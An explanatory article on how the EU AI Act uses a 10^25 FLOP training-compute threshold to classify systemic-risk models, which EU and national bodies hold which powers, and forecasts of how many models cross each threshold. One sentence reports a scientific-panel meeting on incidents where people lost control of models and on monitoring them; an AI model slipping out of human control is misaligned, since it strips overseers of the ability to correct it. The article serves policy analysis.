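# Public bodies that classify highly capable AI models by training compute

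## Why regulators sort AI models by training compute

A foundation model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that other people can adapt to many tasks. European Union law regulates most such models as general-purpose AI models. The statutory definition, which Open Future (2025) reproduces, requires "significant generality" and competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". Some governments want to place heavier duties on the most capable of these models, so they need a test to identify them. The EU and, for a time, the US federal government chose a test based on the amount of computation used to train the model.

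The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations are "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. Crossing such a threshold triggers duties to report, to evaluate the model's capabilities and to monitor incidents, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a law-journal article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI).

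### What training compute is

To train a model, a developer passes data through it and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters, so that its predictions improve. This arithmetic is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single step, such as one multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training.

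In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) warn against confusing training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, with the speed of a chip, which engineers state in FLOP per second. The difference is like that between the distance a car has travelled and its speed. In their example, an NVIDIA A100, a processor built for AI work, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week at full speed, which real training runs do not sustain. The American threshold, 10^26, was ten times higher.

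### Why more compute has tended to mean more capability

A developer with more compute can train a model with more parameters on more data. Researchers have found that as all three grow together, the model's loss (its prediction error) falls along a fairly smooth curve. They call these patterns scaling laws. The curve also holds for data outside the training set, which suggests that larger models generalise better rather than just memorise more.

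Regulators care less about a model's loss than about what it can do, and capabilities track training compute less closely than loss does. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring, because a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct sum hides gradual progress. The paper responds that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, since a sum is either right or wrong. Whatever their cause, these jumps are a reason to examine large models closely, because smaller ones may give no warning of what a larger one can do. But they are equally a reason to doubt that anyone can set a threshold at the FLOP count where danger begins.

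Scaling laws are empirical summaries of past training runs, and Heim and Koessler allow that a new method of building AI could weaken them. Policymakers found the laws persuasive because, as the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, the models trained with the most compute were broadly the most capable.

### Four properties that suit a regulator

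Developers can estimate training compute before they start. A large run uses tens of thousands of processors, so a company plans the model's design and the amount of data in advance. This lets a regulator impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft. Capability tests come too late for that because they require a model to test.

Training compute is also a single number that can be compared across different hardware. This matters in law because, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, another LawAI paper, points out, nobody can comply with or enforce a rule for a category of product without some way to determine which products fall in it. There are many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance, and they go out of date. A developer can also tune a model to a particular benchmark score without much changing what the model can do. It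 is harder to get under a compute threshold this way because, for a given design and training method, using less compute produces a weaker model.

Outsiders can, in principle, check the compute figure afterwards. Cloud companies already bill customers by chip-hours, and an auditor could use those records without seeing the model's design or training data. However, the 2024 LawAI article found no industry standard for measuring, auditing or reporting compute.

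The last attraction of a high threshold is that few developers can afford to reach it, so it spares universities and most small companies. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and of 10^26 at about $70 million. Their estimates assume a chip rental price that they call optimistic, and leave out salaries and every experiment before the final run. Whole projects cost far more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million.

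This property is weakening fastest. The amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled roughly every two years. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. It also reported that the European Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

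### A first filter

Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They reason that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but that each correlation is imperfect. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals, banks or power grids would withstand an attack.

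They conclude that a threshold should work as an initial filter. A developer whose model crosses it should have to notify the regulator and examine the model, and the safeguards required should depend on the results. The cruder the test, the lighter and more provisional the duties it triggers should be. Other regulators already work this way. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks it creates, even though reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

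A training-compute threshold can still miss risky models. Techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Developers can also use less compute in training and more when the model answers questions, and some small specialised models, such as those for chemistry, pose serious risks with very little compute. LawAI has argued that a threshold will go out of date unless it is revised, and that it may then cover large models that have proved manageable and miss smaller ones that have become powerful.

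### The 2023 negotiations

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their use rather than by training compute, with strict rules for uses such as hiring or policing. The member states' governments agreed their position in the Council in December 2022, days after ChatGPT was launched. Parliament, which had more time to react, voted in June 2023 for duties on the providers of all foundation models. This drew complaints that the duties would burden smaller companies too heavily.

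In September 2023 The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), a think-tank blueprint, argued for sorting the models into tiers based on risk. Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023) reported that on 17 October the Spanish presidency of the Council shared a paper with possible compromises for the negotiating session on 24 October. The paper proposed basic transparency for all foundation models, further duties for "very capable foundation models", and a separate tier for systems with very many users. Computing power would identify the very capable models, though the paper conceded that "very capable" had no widely accepted definition. After the session the negotiators reportedly agreed on tiers, but Morgan Lewis' *European trilogue session on EU AI Act concludes with questions remaining* (2023) noted that the criteria for the upper tier still had to be worked out.

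Industry criticized the proposed test immediately. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with three AI companies, denied any correlation between a given amount of compute and a model's capabilities. That was an overstatement. The statement also wrongly defined the measure as operations per second, which describes a machine's speed rather than the size of a training run. Its objection that any fixed figure would need constant updating has held up better.

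In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google accepted that scale and capability were associated, but only while the model's architecture, training algorithm and data stayed the same, and in practice all of them keep changing. It gave the example of two models with equal compute, only one of which had been thoroughly tested for safety. The example is a good argument against using compute to measure risk, but a weak one against using compute to decide whose testing to inspect, because the regulator inspects testing to find out which of the two models it is dealing with. Google preferred performance tests, which it likened to crash tests for cars, but admitted that such tests were "not commonly established or defined".

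Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023) proposed sorting models by their demonstrated effect on society instead of by training compute. Its candidate measures included the number of paying customers and the number of applications built on a model. It also proposed letting the Commission's planned AI Office, which would supervise these models, set the threshold and change it quickly. Regulators can observe a model's impact only after release, so relying on it would mean giving up the chance to act beforehand, though impact is arguably closer to what the public cares about.

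### Bas's proposal and the final text

Guillem Bas tried to supply the missing definition in *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, a note written after the October session and the American order. Bas worked at the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, an organisation concerned with global catastrophic risks. He suggested starting with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP of training compute. He counted about ten models from seven organisations above it, and listed nine of them with estimates from the research group Epoch.

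| Model | Developer | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 21.0 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 7.34 |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 3.87 |
| Falcon 180B | TII | 2.78 |
| Minerva | Google | 2.74 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 2.58 |
| PaLM | Google | 2.53 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B | Microsoft, NVIDIA | 1.17 |
| Ernie 3.0 Titan | Baidu | 1.04 |

Bas weighed the risks of setting the threshold too low and too high. A threshold of 10^23 would have added around twenty models, including open-source projects such as BLOOM that probably could not have afforded to meet the planned duties. But he also wanted the threshold low enough to leave a margin of caution, since users can make a released model more capable with better prompts, added tools or further training.

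However, Bas wanted the Commission to set the figure, rather than the law itself. The Act would have defined a very capable foundation model in words, by a wide range of high capabilities and a resource-intensive training process. The Commission would have set the benchmarks and thresholds in implementing acts, which it uses to fill in the detail of EU laws. Before any update, it would have consulted the Joint Research Centre (its in-house scientific service), the AI Office, benchmarking authorities, and CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the committee that drafts European standards for AI. Bas advised against using benchmarks for the time being, because a developer could train a model to underperform on them, but he wanted the regulator to be free to add them later.

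The negotiators almost had no binding rules to which a compute threshold could apply. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that on 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper asking for a code of conduct in place of rules for foundation models. The negotiators kept the tiers, and the political agreement of 8 December set the threshold at 10^25. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, compute was raised late in the debate, and the figures under discussion ran from 10^21 to 10^26. That hundred-thousand-fold range suggests that the choice depended as much on judgement about whom to regulate as on evidence about where risk begins. Of the nine models in Bas's list, only GPT-4 exceeded the threshold.

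The final Act sets the threshold ten times higher than Bas's design did and writes it into the law itself, in Article 51. A threshold set in statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court, but an agency can draw on technical expertise and change its threshold faster. The EU combined elements of both approaches by letting the Commission amend the threshold by delegated act, a binding measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission may also place a model below the threshold in the top class, and a provider whose model is above it may argue that the model does not belong in that class.

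Under either design, public officials must set the threshold and keep it current. They need a rule for which computation counts towards the total, and a way to check the figure a developer declares even though the developer holds nearly all the records. They must also decide how to treat models that are more or less dangerous than their compute suggests. Finally, an authority must have the power to penalise companies that fail to notify or give a false figure.

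## Which European bodies hold which powers

In the EU, only the European Commission can decide that a model belongs in the top class or act against its provider under the rules for models. National regulators supervise many of the products that other companies build on the model. This split follows the AI Act's distinction between a model and an AI system. According to the Commission's answers to common questions about the Act, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. OpenAI's GPT-4 is a model, while the chatbot ChatGPT is a system.

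### The Commission and its AI Office

*Article 88*, in activeMind.legal's edition of the Act, gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" Chapter V, which covers general-purpose AI models and sets out both the classification rules and the providers' duties. A national authority therefore cannot classify a model, overturn a classification or fine a provider for ignoring one.

Article 88 also requires the Commission to entrust this work to the AI Office. The Office is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and the Act's definitions treat every reference to it as a reference to the Commission. Its officials may examine a notification or test a model, but the Commission and its politically appointed members are legally responsible for the outcome. *Article 64 AI Office*, in Springlex's edition, requires the Commission to develop the Union's "expertise and capabilities"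 in AI through the Office, and requires member states to make the Office's tasks easier.

The European Commission can both classify models and change the compute threshold used to classify them. *Article 51*, in the Commission's consolidated text, requires it to amend the threshold by delegated act when technical progress makes this necessary. Parliament or the Council can block such an act or revoke the Commission's power to adopt one, but neither can write a different figure into it.

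Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

### The scientific panel and its secretariat

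The scientific panel provides most of the outside expertise. Its members advise the AI Office on how to classify and evaluate models, and can warn it about a particular model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules and caps it at 60 members. The Commission chooses the members after a public call, and they serve renewable two-year terms.

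If suitable candidates apply, the Commission must appoint one to three nationals of each country in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Nationals of those countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats. When candidates are equally qualified, the Commission prefers those of the under-represented gender.

The European Commission began seeking members for its AI Scientific Panel in June 2025 (*Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025) and later filled all 60 places. The Commission's public page for the panel, *AI Scientific Panel*, lists at least one national of every member state. Eleven members, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, come from outside the European Economic Area, one fewer than the rules allow. Most of the 60 work at universities. The members' fields include testing what models can do, assessing cyber-attack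 risks and measuring compute, which is useful because the law relies on a compute threshold. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

Panel members serve in a personal capacity and publish declarations of interest. During their term, they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The ban does not cover earlier work. A stricter ban would have excluded some of the most useful candidates, since much of the experience of testing very large models comes from working with the companies that make them.

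The panel is less independent of the Commission. The Commission selects the members, appoints the chair on their recommendation, and pays them only for work that the AI Office has requested. The Office jointly runs the panel's secretariat with the Joint Research Centre, which cannot make decisions about models. The secretariat must agree to the panel's rules of procedure, manages conflicts of interest and passes on requests for help from member states. As one safeguard against the Commission quietly ignoring unwelcome advice, the secretariat must publish the panel's opinions, except where this would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the Union's strategic interests.

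The panel cannot itself demand anything from a provider. A member who needs information for a task needs the support of a third of the panel and must then ask the AI Office, which weighs the need against the provider's trade secrets. If the Office agrees, the Commission sends the request, and only the members working on that task see the reply. The Office may refuse if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality. A formal warning about a model requires a majority of all panel members.

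On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models. The agenda also covered recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, and how well people can monitor what models are doing.

### Governments, standards bodies and courts

Member states follow the Commission's work through the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where each has one representative. The AI Office must consult the Board before it evaluates a model, and the Board can give the Commission an opinion on a warning from the scientific panel. The Board has no vote on whether a model belongs in the top class. Governments that oppose a new threshold have more power in the Council, which can veto it.

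Standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC write the technical detail that engineers need to check compliance with a legal duty, and they do so at the Commission's request. If a company follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that the company meets the duties the standard covers. The standards bodies cannot change the compute threshold or exempt a model from it, but their late delivery of standards for high-risk AI systems was one reason legislators postponed the duties on those systems in 2026.

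Model providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they meet their duties, if the AI Office and the Board have found the code adequate. Unlike a standard, a code does not give providers a legal presumption that they comply.

A provider that disputes a classification can sue the Commission before the General Court in Luxembourg, then appeal to the Court of Justice. The judges can annul an unlawful decision, but they do not classify the model themselves. They can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

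| Task | Who decides | Who advises, asks or objects |
|---|---|---|
| Change the compute threshold | Commission | Scientific panel advises; Parliament or Council can block |
| Place a model in the top class | Commission | Scientific panel can warn; Board can give an opinion on the warning |
| Demand information from a model's provider | Commission | Scientific panel and national authorities can ask it to |
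| Evaluate a model | AI Office | Board is consulted; panel members may carry out the work |
| Supervise a system whose developer also built the model | AI Office, with exceptions | National authorities can ask it to act |
| Supervise a system that another company built on the model | Usually a national authority | Scientific panel can assist; AI Office can supply information about the model |
| Write harmonised standards | European standards bodies | Commission requests the standards and lists them |
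| Review the Commission's decisions | EU courts | The provider brings the case |

### What the Digital Omnibus moved to Brussels

The last large change to this division of powers came in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act. Its official text is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Omnibus postponed deadlines for high-risk systems, which drew most of the press attention. It also changed how the AI Office and national authorities divide powers over AI systems, but not over models, which the Commission already controlled exclusively.

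The original Act allowed the AI Office to supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying model. The Omnibus gives the Office sole authority over these systems and extends that authority to cases where the two providers belong to the same undertaking, meaning one business with its parent and sister companies. A developer can no longer change its supervisor by placing the model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another. The Office also gains authority over AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines, which the Commission already supervises under the Digital Services Act.

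National authorities remain responsible for several exceptions, namely AI systems related to regulated products such as medical devices, systems used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border agencies and financial institutions provide. Although the Digital Omnibus moved more supervision to Brussels than away from it, some of these exceptions narrow the AI Office's earlier role. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists several fields for which the Office "will no longer be responsible".

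The AI Office gained investigative powers along with its new exclusive competence. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates these powers from 2 August 2026. The Office may order a company to give access to an AI system and explain it, or to preserve data and documents. Its officials may enter business premises in the Union, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If a company resists, the national authority must help the officials, with the police if necessary. If national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive but may not question whether the investigation is needed. The Office can also accept binding promises from a company instead of making a finding against it. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into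 Force* (2026) compares these powers to those of European competition regulators.

The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office these new powers to supervise the AI systems listed in Article 75, not models as such, and left its older powers over model providers unchanged. If the Office suspects that a company has understated a model's training compute, it can demand documents and evaluate the model, but it cannot use the new article to search the company's Dublin office for training records. It could search that office if it suspected that the company's chatbot broke the Act's transparency rules.

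The separation may be less strict in practice. The AI Office can use what it gathers under the new powers "only for the purpose of this Regulation", and the rules on models are part of the same regulation. Officials who find evidence about a model while lawfully inspecting a system therefore seem able to use it in a case about the model, but they cannot invent a complaint about the system as a pretext. A search in Europe also might not find much, because the power covers only premises in the Union and many of the largest developers train their models elsewhere.

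In a smaller change that does concern models, the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by implementing act. Formal approval would have given the code general validity across the Union, but the legislators considered it unnecessary for a document with limited legal effect.

### National authorities

Every member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market, and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that test them. The text of Article 70 in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 70 Designation of national competent authorities and single points of contact* requires these authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias". Each state must also name a single point of contact so that the AI Office knows which of several national regulators to contact.

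Member states have organised this work differently. Germany gave the contact role to the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulated telecommunications, energy and railways. The agency's *Single Point of Contact* describes the role as the central link to the AI Office and other member states' authorities. Spain created a dedicated agency, AESIA. The Dutch data protection authority and digital infrastructure inspectorate advised their government in 2024 to spread the work across existing sector regulators, with the two of them coordinating. A specialist agency can concentrate scarce staff, while a sector regulator already knows the banks or hospitals where a system runs.

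Many member states were late in naming their national authorities. In a letter, the European Commission reminded them that they had to do so, and report on the authorities' funding and staff, by 2 August 2025. In July 2026 the legislators still gave the delay in setting up national authorities as a reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, a running list of national contact points, has no entry for Austria. It marks with an asterisk each country whose designation still awaits final adoption, so counting the names on the list would overstate how many states have finished.

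### What a national regulator can do about a systemic-risk model

Suppose a firm in Hamburg sells software for screening job applicants, built on another company's systemic-risk model, and applicants complain that it rejects older people. The Act treats recruitment software as high-risk, and a German authority supervises this product because the firm did not develop the model. The authority can demand the firm's documents, have the software tested and, if the faults persist, order it off the German market. Under the Omnibus, the detailed duties for such software will apply only from 2 December 2027.

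The investigation may require information about the model, which the Hamburg firm probably knows little about. If the German authority cannot get the information it needs despite making all appropriate efforts, it may send the AI Office a reasoned request under Article 75(3). The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant to deciding whether the software complies. The authority must keep what it receives confidential, and it does not get a general right to inspect the model.

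Article 88 of the AI Act lets a market surveillance authority ask the Commission to use its powers over a model's provider where this is "necessary and proportionate" to the authority's own work. The Commission may agree and demand documents, test the model or reconsider its classification. It may also decline, and Article 88 sets no deadline for an answer.

The procedure is stricter when the complaint concerns a system under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, such as a chatbot run by the model's developer. In its request, the national authority must set out the facts and the provisions it believes the company has broken. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying either that it intends to act or why it does not. If it proceeds, it must keep the national authority informed of major developments. The European Parliament and Council created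 this right in the Omnibus but did not extend it to requests about models, though a fault in a model can affect every product built on it.

A national authority can also ask the scientific panel for help with a technical question. The authority's government may have to pay for the experts' time, at the rate the Commission pays.

### The argument over central supervision

Classification is the task that most clearly belongs with a single body. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations has the same training compute whether the customer is in Portugal or Poland. If 27 authorities each checked the figure, they would all request the same records. If two of them disagreed, the model would be classified differently in their countries, and its provider would have duties in one that it did not have in the other.

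Expertise is also scarce, as few people have reconstructed the compute of a large training run or tested a leading model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks. A state that was late even in naming its authority is unlikely to hire them quickly. When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus, it made the related argument that central oversight of systems built on general-purpose models would reduce fragmentation for their developers. The Commission was arguing for a larger role for itself, but developers do have an interest in dealing with one supervisor.

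The EU could also get a single decision per provider without central supervision. Under its data protection law, the authority of the country where a company has its main European establishment takes the lead, which has made Ireland's regulator responsible for several of the largest American technology companies. With a similar rule for AI models, supervision of a provider across the whole Union would depend on one country's budget and hiring, and that country might be reluctant to press a large local employer.

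The more serious objection is to making the Commission the central body. Article 70 explicitly requires national authorities to be independent, while Article 88 gives supervision of models to the Commission, which also makes industrial and trade policy. The Commission wants European companies to adopt AI faster and describes its approach to the Act as "innovation friendly". Its AI Office invites European AI providers to present their products to public innovation hubs. During trade talks with Washington, the Commission might also hesitate to act against an American developer.

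Defenders of the arrangement can reply that the EU treaties require the Commission to be independent of national governments, and that it has enforced competition law for decades while pursuing industrial policy. Companies can challenge its decisions in court, but this protects them from unfair treatment better than it protects the public from inaction, because judges mainly review decisions the Commission has taken. If the Commission never examines a model, there may be little to contest, and no national authority can act in its place.

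An independent EU agency would keep the benefits of one supervisor and partly shield enforcement from political pressure. But since its 1958 *Meroni* judgment, the Court of Justice has limited how much discretion EU institutions may delegate to outside bodies, and deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk takes a good deal of discretion. The agency could more safely do only the measurement and testing while the Commission made the final decision, but that decision would again be subject to political pressure.

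A central body's distance from local harm is a weaker objection to its classifying models than to its supervising systems. A labour inspector in Lisbon may notice that a recruitment tool mistreats applicants long before an official in Brussels does, and complaints arrive in Portuguese. The exceptions for finance, policing and critical infrastructure partly address this by leaving supervision of those systems to authorities that know the sector. Local knowledge does not help anyone count the operations in a training run, but it can show that a model below the threshold is doing damage on a large scale. A national request under Article 88 should therefore get the same four-month reply that the Omnibus guarantees for systems.

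## Setting the threshold and revising it

### The presumption and the duty to amend it

A model belongs in the EU's top class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51(2) presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total has these capabilities.

Under the presumption, the provider has to argue that a model above the threshold does not belong in the class, and the Commission has to argue that a model below it does. Raising the threshold therefore shifts some of this work from companies to officials without changing the definition of the class.

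Under Article 51(3), in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, but the paragraph does not specify whether to raise or lower it. It gives two examples of developments that might make an amendment necessary. One is algorithmic improvement, which is a reason to lower the threshold because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. The other is more efficient hardware, which is a reason to raise it because developers can afford larger training runs.

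They also set no date. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that the Commission can choose when to adopt such measures if the underlying law sets no deadline. The EU courts sometimes enforce a duty of this kind. In 2015 Sweden won a case against the Commission for failing to adopt delegated acts on hormone-disrupting chemicals, but there the Commission had missed a deadline set in the law. A government suing over the compute threshold would have to prove that an amendment had become "necessary", and judges would probably give the Commission considerable discretion on that point.

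### How a delegated act would pass

The AI Office would first gather evidence. Under the Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble), it should consult scientists, industry and civil society about the threshold, and it can ask its scientific panel for advice. Article 97 then requires the Commission to consult experts named by each member state, who advise but have no vote. The Commission normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment.

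After adopting the act, the Commission sends it to Parliament and the Council at the same time. They have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. The act enters into force if neither objects within that period, or sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object. If either objects, the act does not enter into force and the Commission has to start again.

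Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs grow by about half in three months and more than double in six. A threshold chosen to suit current models will already be somewhat out of date when it takes effect, so the Commission would have to set it with larger future models in mind.

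A delegated act may change only the non-essential elements of a law. Article 51(3) clearly lets the European Commission replace 10^25 with 10^26. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, also mentions introducing additional thresholds. It is less certain that the Commission could replace the number with a formula, such as one tenth of the largest training run so far. The power to "amend the thresholds" arguably covers this, but a provider whose model met the formula's threshold would have reason to dispute that in court.

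### Why the number could go down or up

Suppose that better training methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year. A developer could then match a model that took 10^25 operations in late 2023 with about 1.25 × 10^24 in late 2026. If the first model was dangerous enough to regulate, so is the second, but a threshold of 10^25 would miss it. A regulator who wanted to catch every model at a fixed level of capability would have to keep lowering the threshold.

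Training compute has also become a poorer guide to which model is best. The largest training run that Epoch knows of produced xAI's Grok 4, using about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, assessors did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that it lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

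The case for raising the threshold rests on the growth in training runs. Most developers have used their efficiency gains to build more capable models instead of cheaper ones, so the most advanced models now use more compute, while the threshold has stayed the same. Each year, more models cross 10^25 FLOP even though nobody would call them the most advanced. Their providers still have to meet the top class's obligations, and officials have to supervise them all.

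Whether the threshold should track the most advanced models depends on its purpose. The Act's wording suggests that it should, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with those models, and the Commission's questions and answers refer to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". But if a model could help someone make a biological weapon in 2024, the release of a larger model did not make it harmless. The danger may have fallen if hospitals, software companies and governments have since improved their defences, but someone would have to check whether they have.

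### What the Commission's outside experts recommended

The Joint Research Centre commissioned four outside experts to study these questions. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. Their recommendation does not represent the Commission's position. It is also not wholly independent of the earlier case for compute thresholds, which Heim co-wrote.

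They argued that 10^25 would catch too many models, including older ones that "likely do not pose systemic risks", and that officials could not examine them all properly. They thought a compute threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They did not think it could reliably track a fixed level of capability over time, because nobody can measure algorithmic progress well enough to adjust for it. Measuring that progress at the frontier would mean repeating very large training runs with one technique removed at a time, which would be prohibitively expensive. The study asks whether regulators could pay for some targeted experiments of this kind.

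The study gives better algorithms, society's adaptation to AI and the regulator's limited capacity as reasons to revise the threshold. Limited capacity is a reason to raise it, but this depends on the AI Office's budget rather than on the models, and a critic could fairly answer that the EU should hire more people before it exempts more models.

For each revision, the study proposes choosing how many leading models to cover, checking that the regulator can handle that many, and then setting a threshold that will hold until the next review. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, it roughly doubles in six months, so a threshold meant to last that long has to allow for a doubling. Regulators would also consider the results of their own evaluations, and would raise the threshold if model after model just above it turned out to carry little risk. They would lower it only as a last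 resort, because a lower threshold also covers old models unless the rule specifies a development date.

The study compares three ways to organise the revisions:

- **An automatic link** to the largest known run, for example a tenth of it. This needs no repeated decisions, but providers cannot plan around a figure that depends on their rivals, and a leading company could move it by choosing what to disclose.
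- **Reviews at set dates**, once or twice a year. These leave time for consultation, but providers can time their projects around them, and a breakthrough may come just after one.
- **Continuous assessment** by an expert body. This reacts fastest and builds up knowledge inside the regulator, but it needs permanent staff and gives companies less warning.

The study tentatively prefers continuous assessment, and its summary also suggests reviews twice a year. A standing team could do both by watching developments and reporting at fixed dates. This arrangement fits less well with Article 97, because if the Council or Parliament used the full six months to consider one amendment, the next review would be due before that amendment took effect.

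Two developments would undermine the whole scheme. Developers might stop training larger base models and instead improve existing ones with additional training that uses little compute, in which case compute would no longer be a good guide to capability. Or algorithms might improve faster than training runs grow. The study found no sign of the first in its data and considered the second more pressing. It acknowledged that such judgements date quickly and that its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

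The study's evidence on numbers is weaker than its reasoning. Its forecast of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranges from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide for any office to use in planning its staffing.

### How many models each threshold would catch

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a narrower forecast. It starts with the total supply of computation for AI and works down to individual models. Data on past models suggest that this supply grows 6.3-fold a year, while a more detailed forecast by another researcher suggests 3.4-fold. The paper gives the second figure three times the weight of the first, which yields growth of 4.1-fold a year. It assumes that developers will use 40% of the supply to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for those released in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models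 and to experiments.

They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, the share of a year's training compute that went to models of size m or smaller was close to (m/M)^k, where M is the size of that year's largest model and k is between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest use 90% of the compute, and those in the next factor of ten use 9%. In 2023, for example, the models in the data used about 1.35 × 10^26 operations. The largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25, and models within a factor of ten of it used about 90% of the total.

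Finally, the simulation draws models at random in each size band until the band's compute runs out, and counts how many exceed each threshold. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times, varying the assumptions. The table gives the median for each year and, in brackets, the range that covers 90% of the runs. The first three rows are running totals, while the last counts only models released that year.

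| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models crossing either of the thresholds that governments had chosen increases every year. Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would therefore do little more than delay the increase in models covered. In the median forecast, 24 models exceed 10^26 by the end of 2026, more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues wanted to single out, and the total more than triples over the following two years.

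Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell inside their predicted ranges. This is only weak evidence that the method works, since they had fitted it to data that included those years. Their forecast may also count models that the AI Office would not supervise, because some may never reach the European market and some video generators may not qualify as general-purpose. It leaves out companies that modify someone else's model heavily enough to take on duties of their own, and its database omits many less prominent models.

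Epoch AI's list names 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, but in November 2026 its latest entries were from mid-2025. That count agrees well with Kumar and Manning's forecast, which had medians of 23 models at the end of 2024 and 45 a year later, with a midpoint of 34. The list can't be used to check the forecast for 2026.

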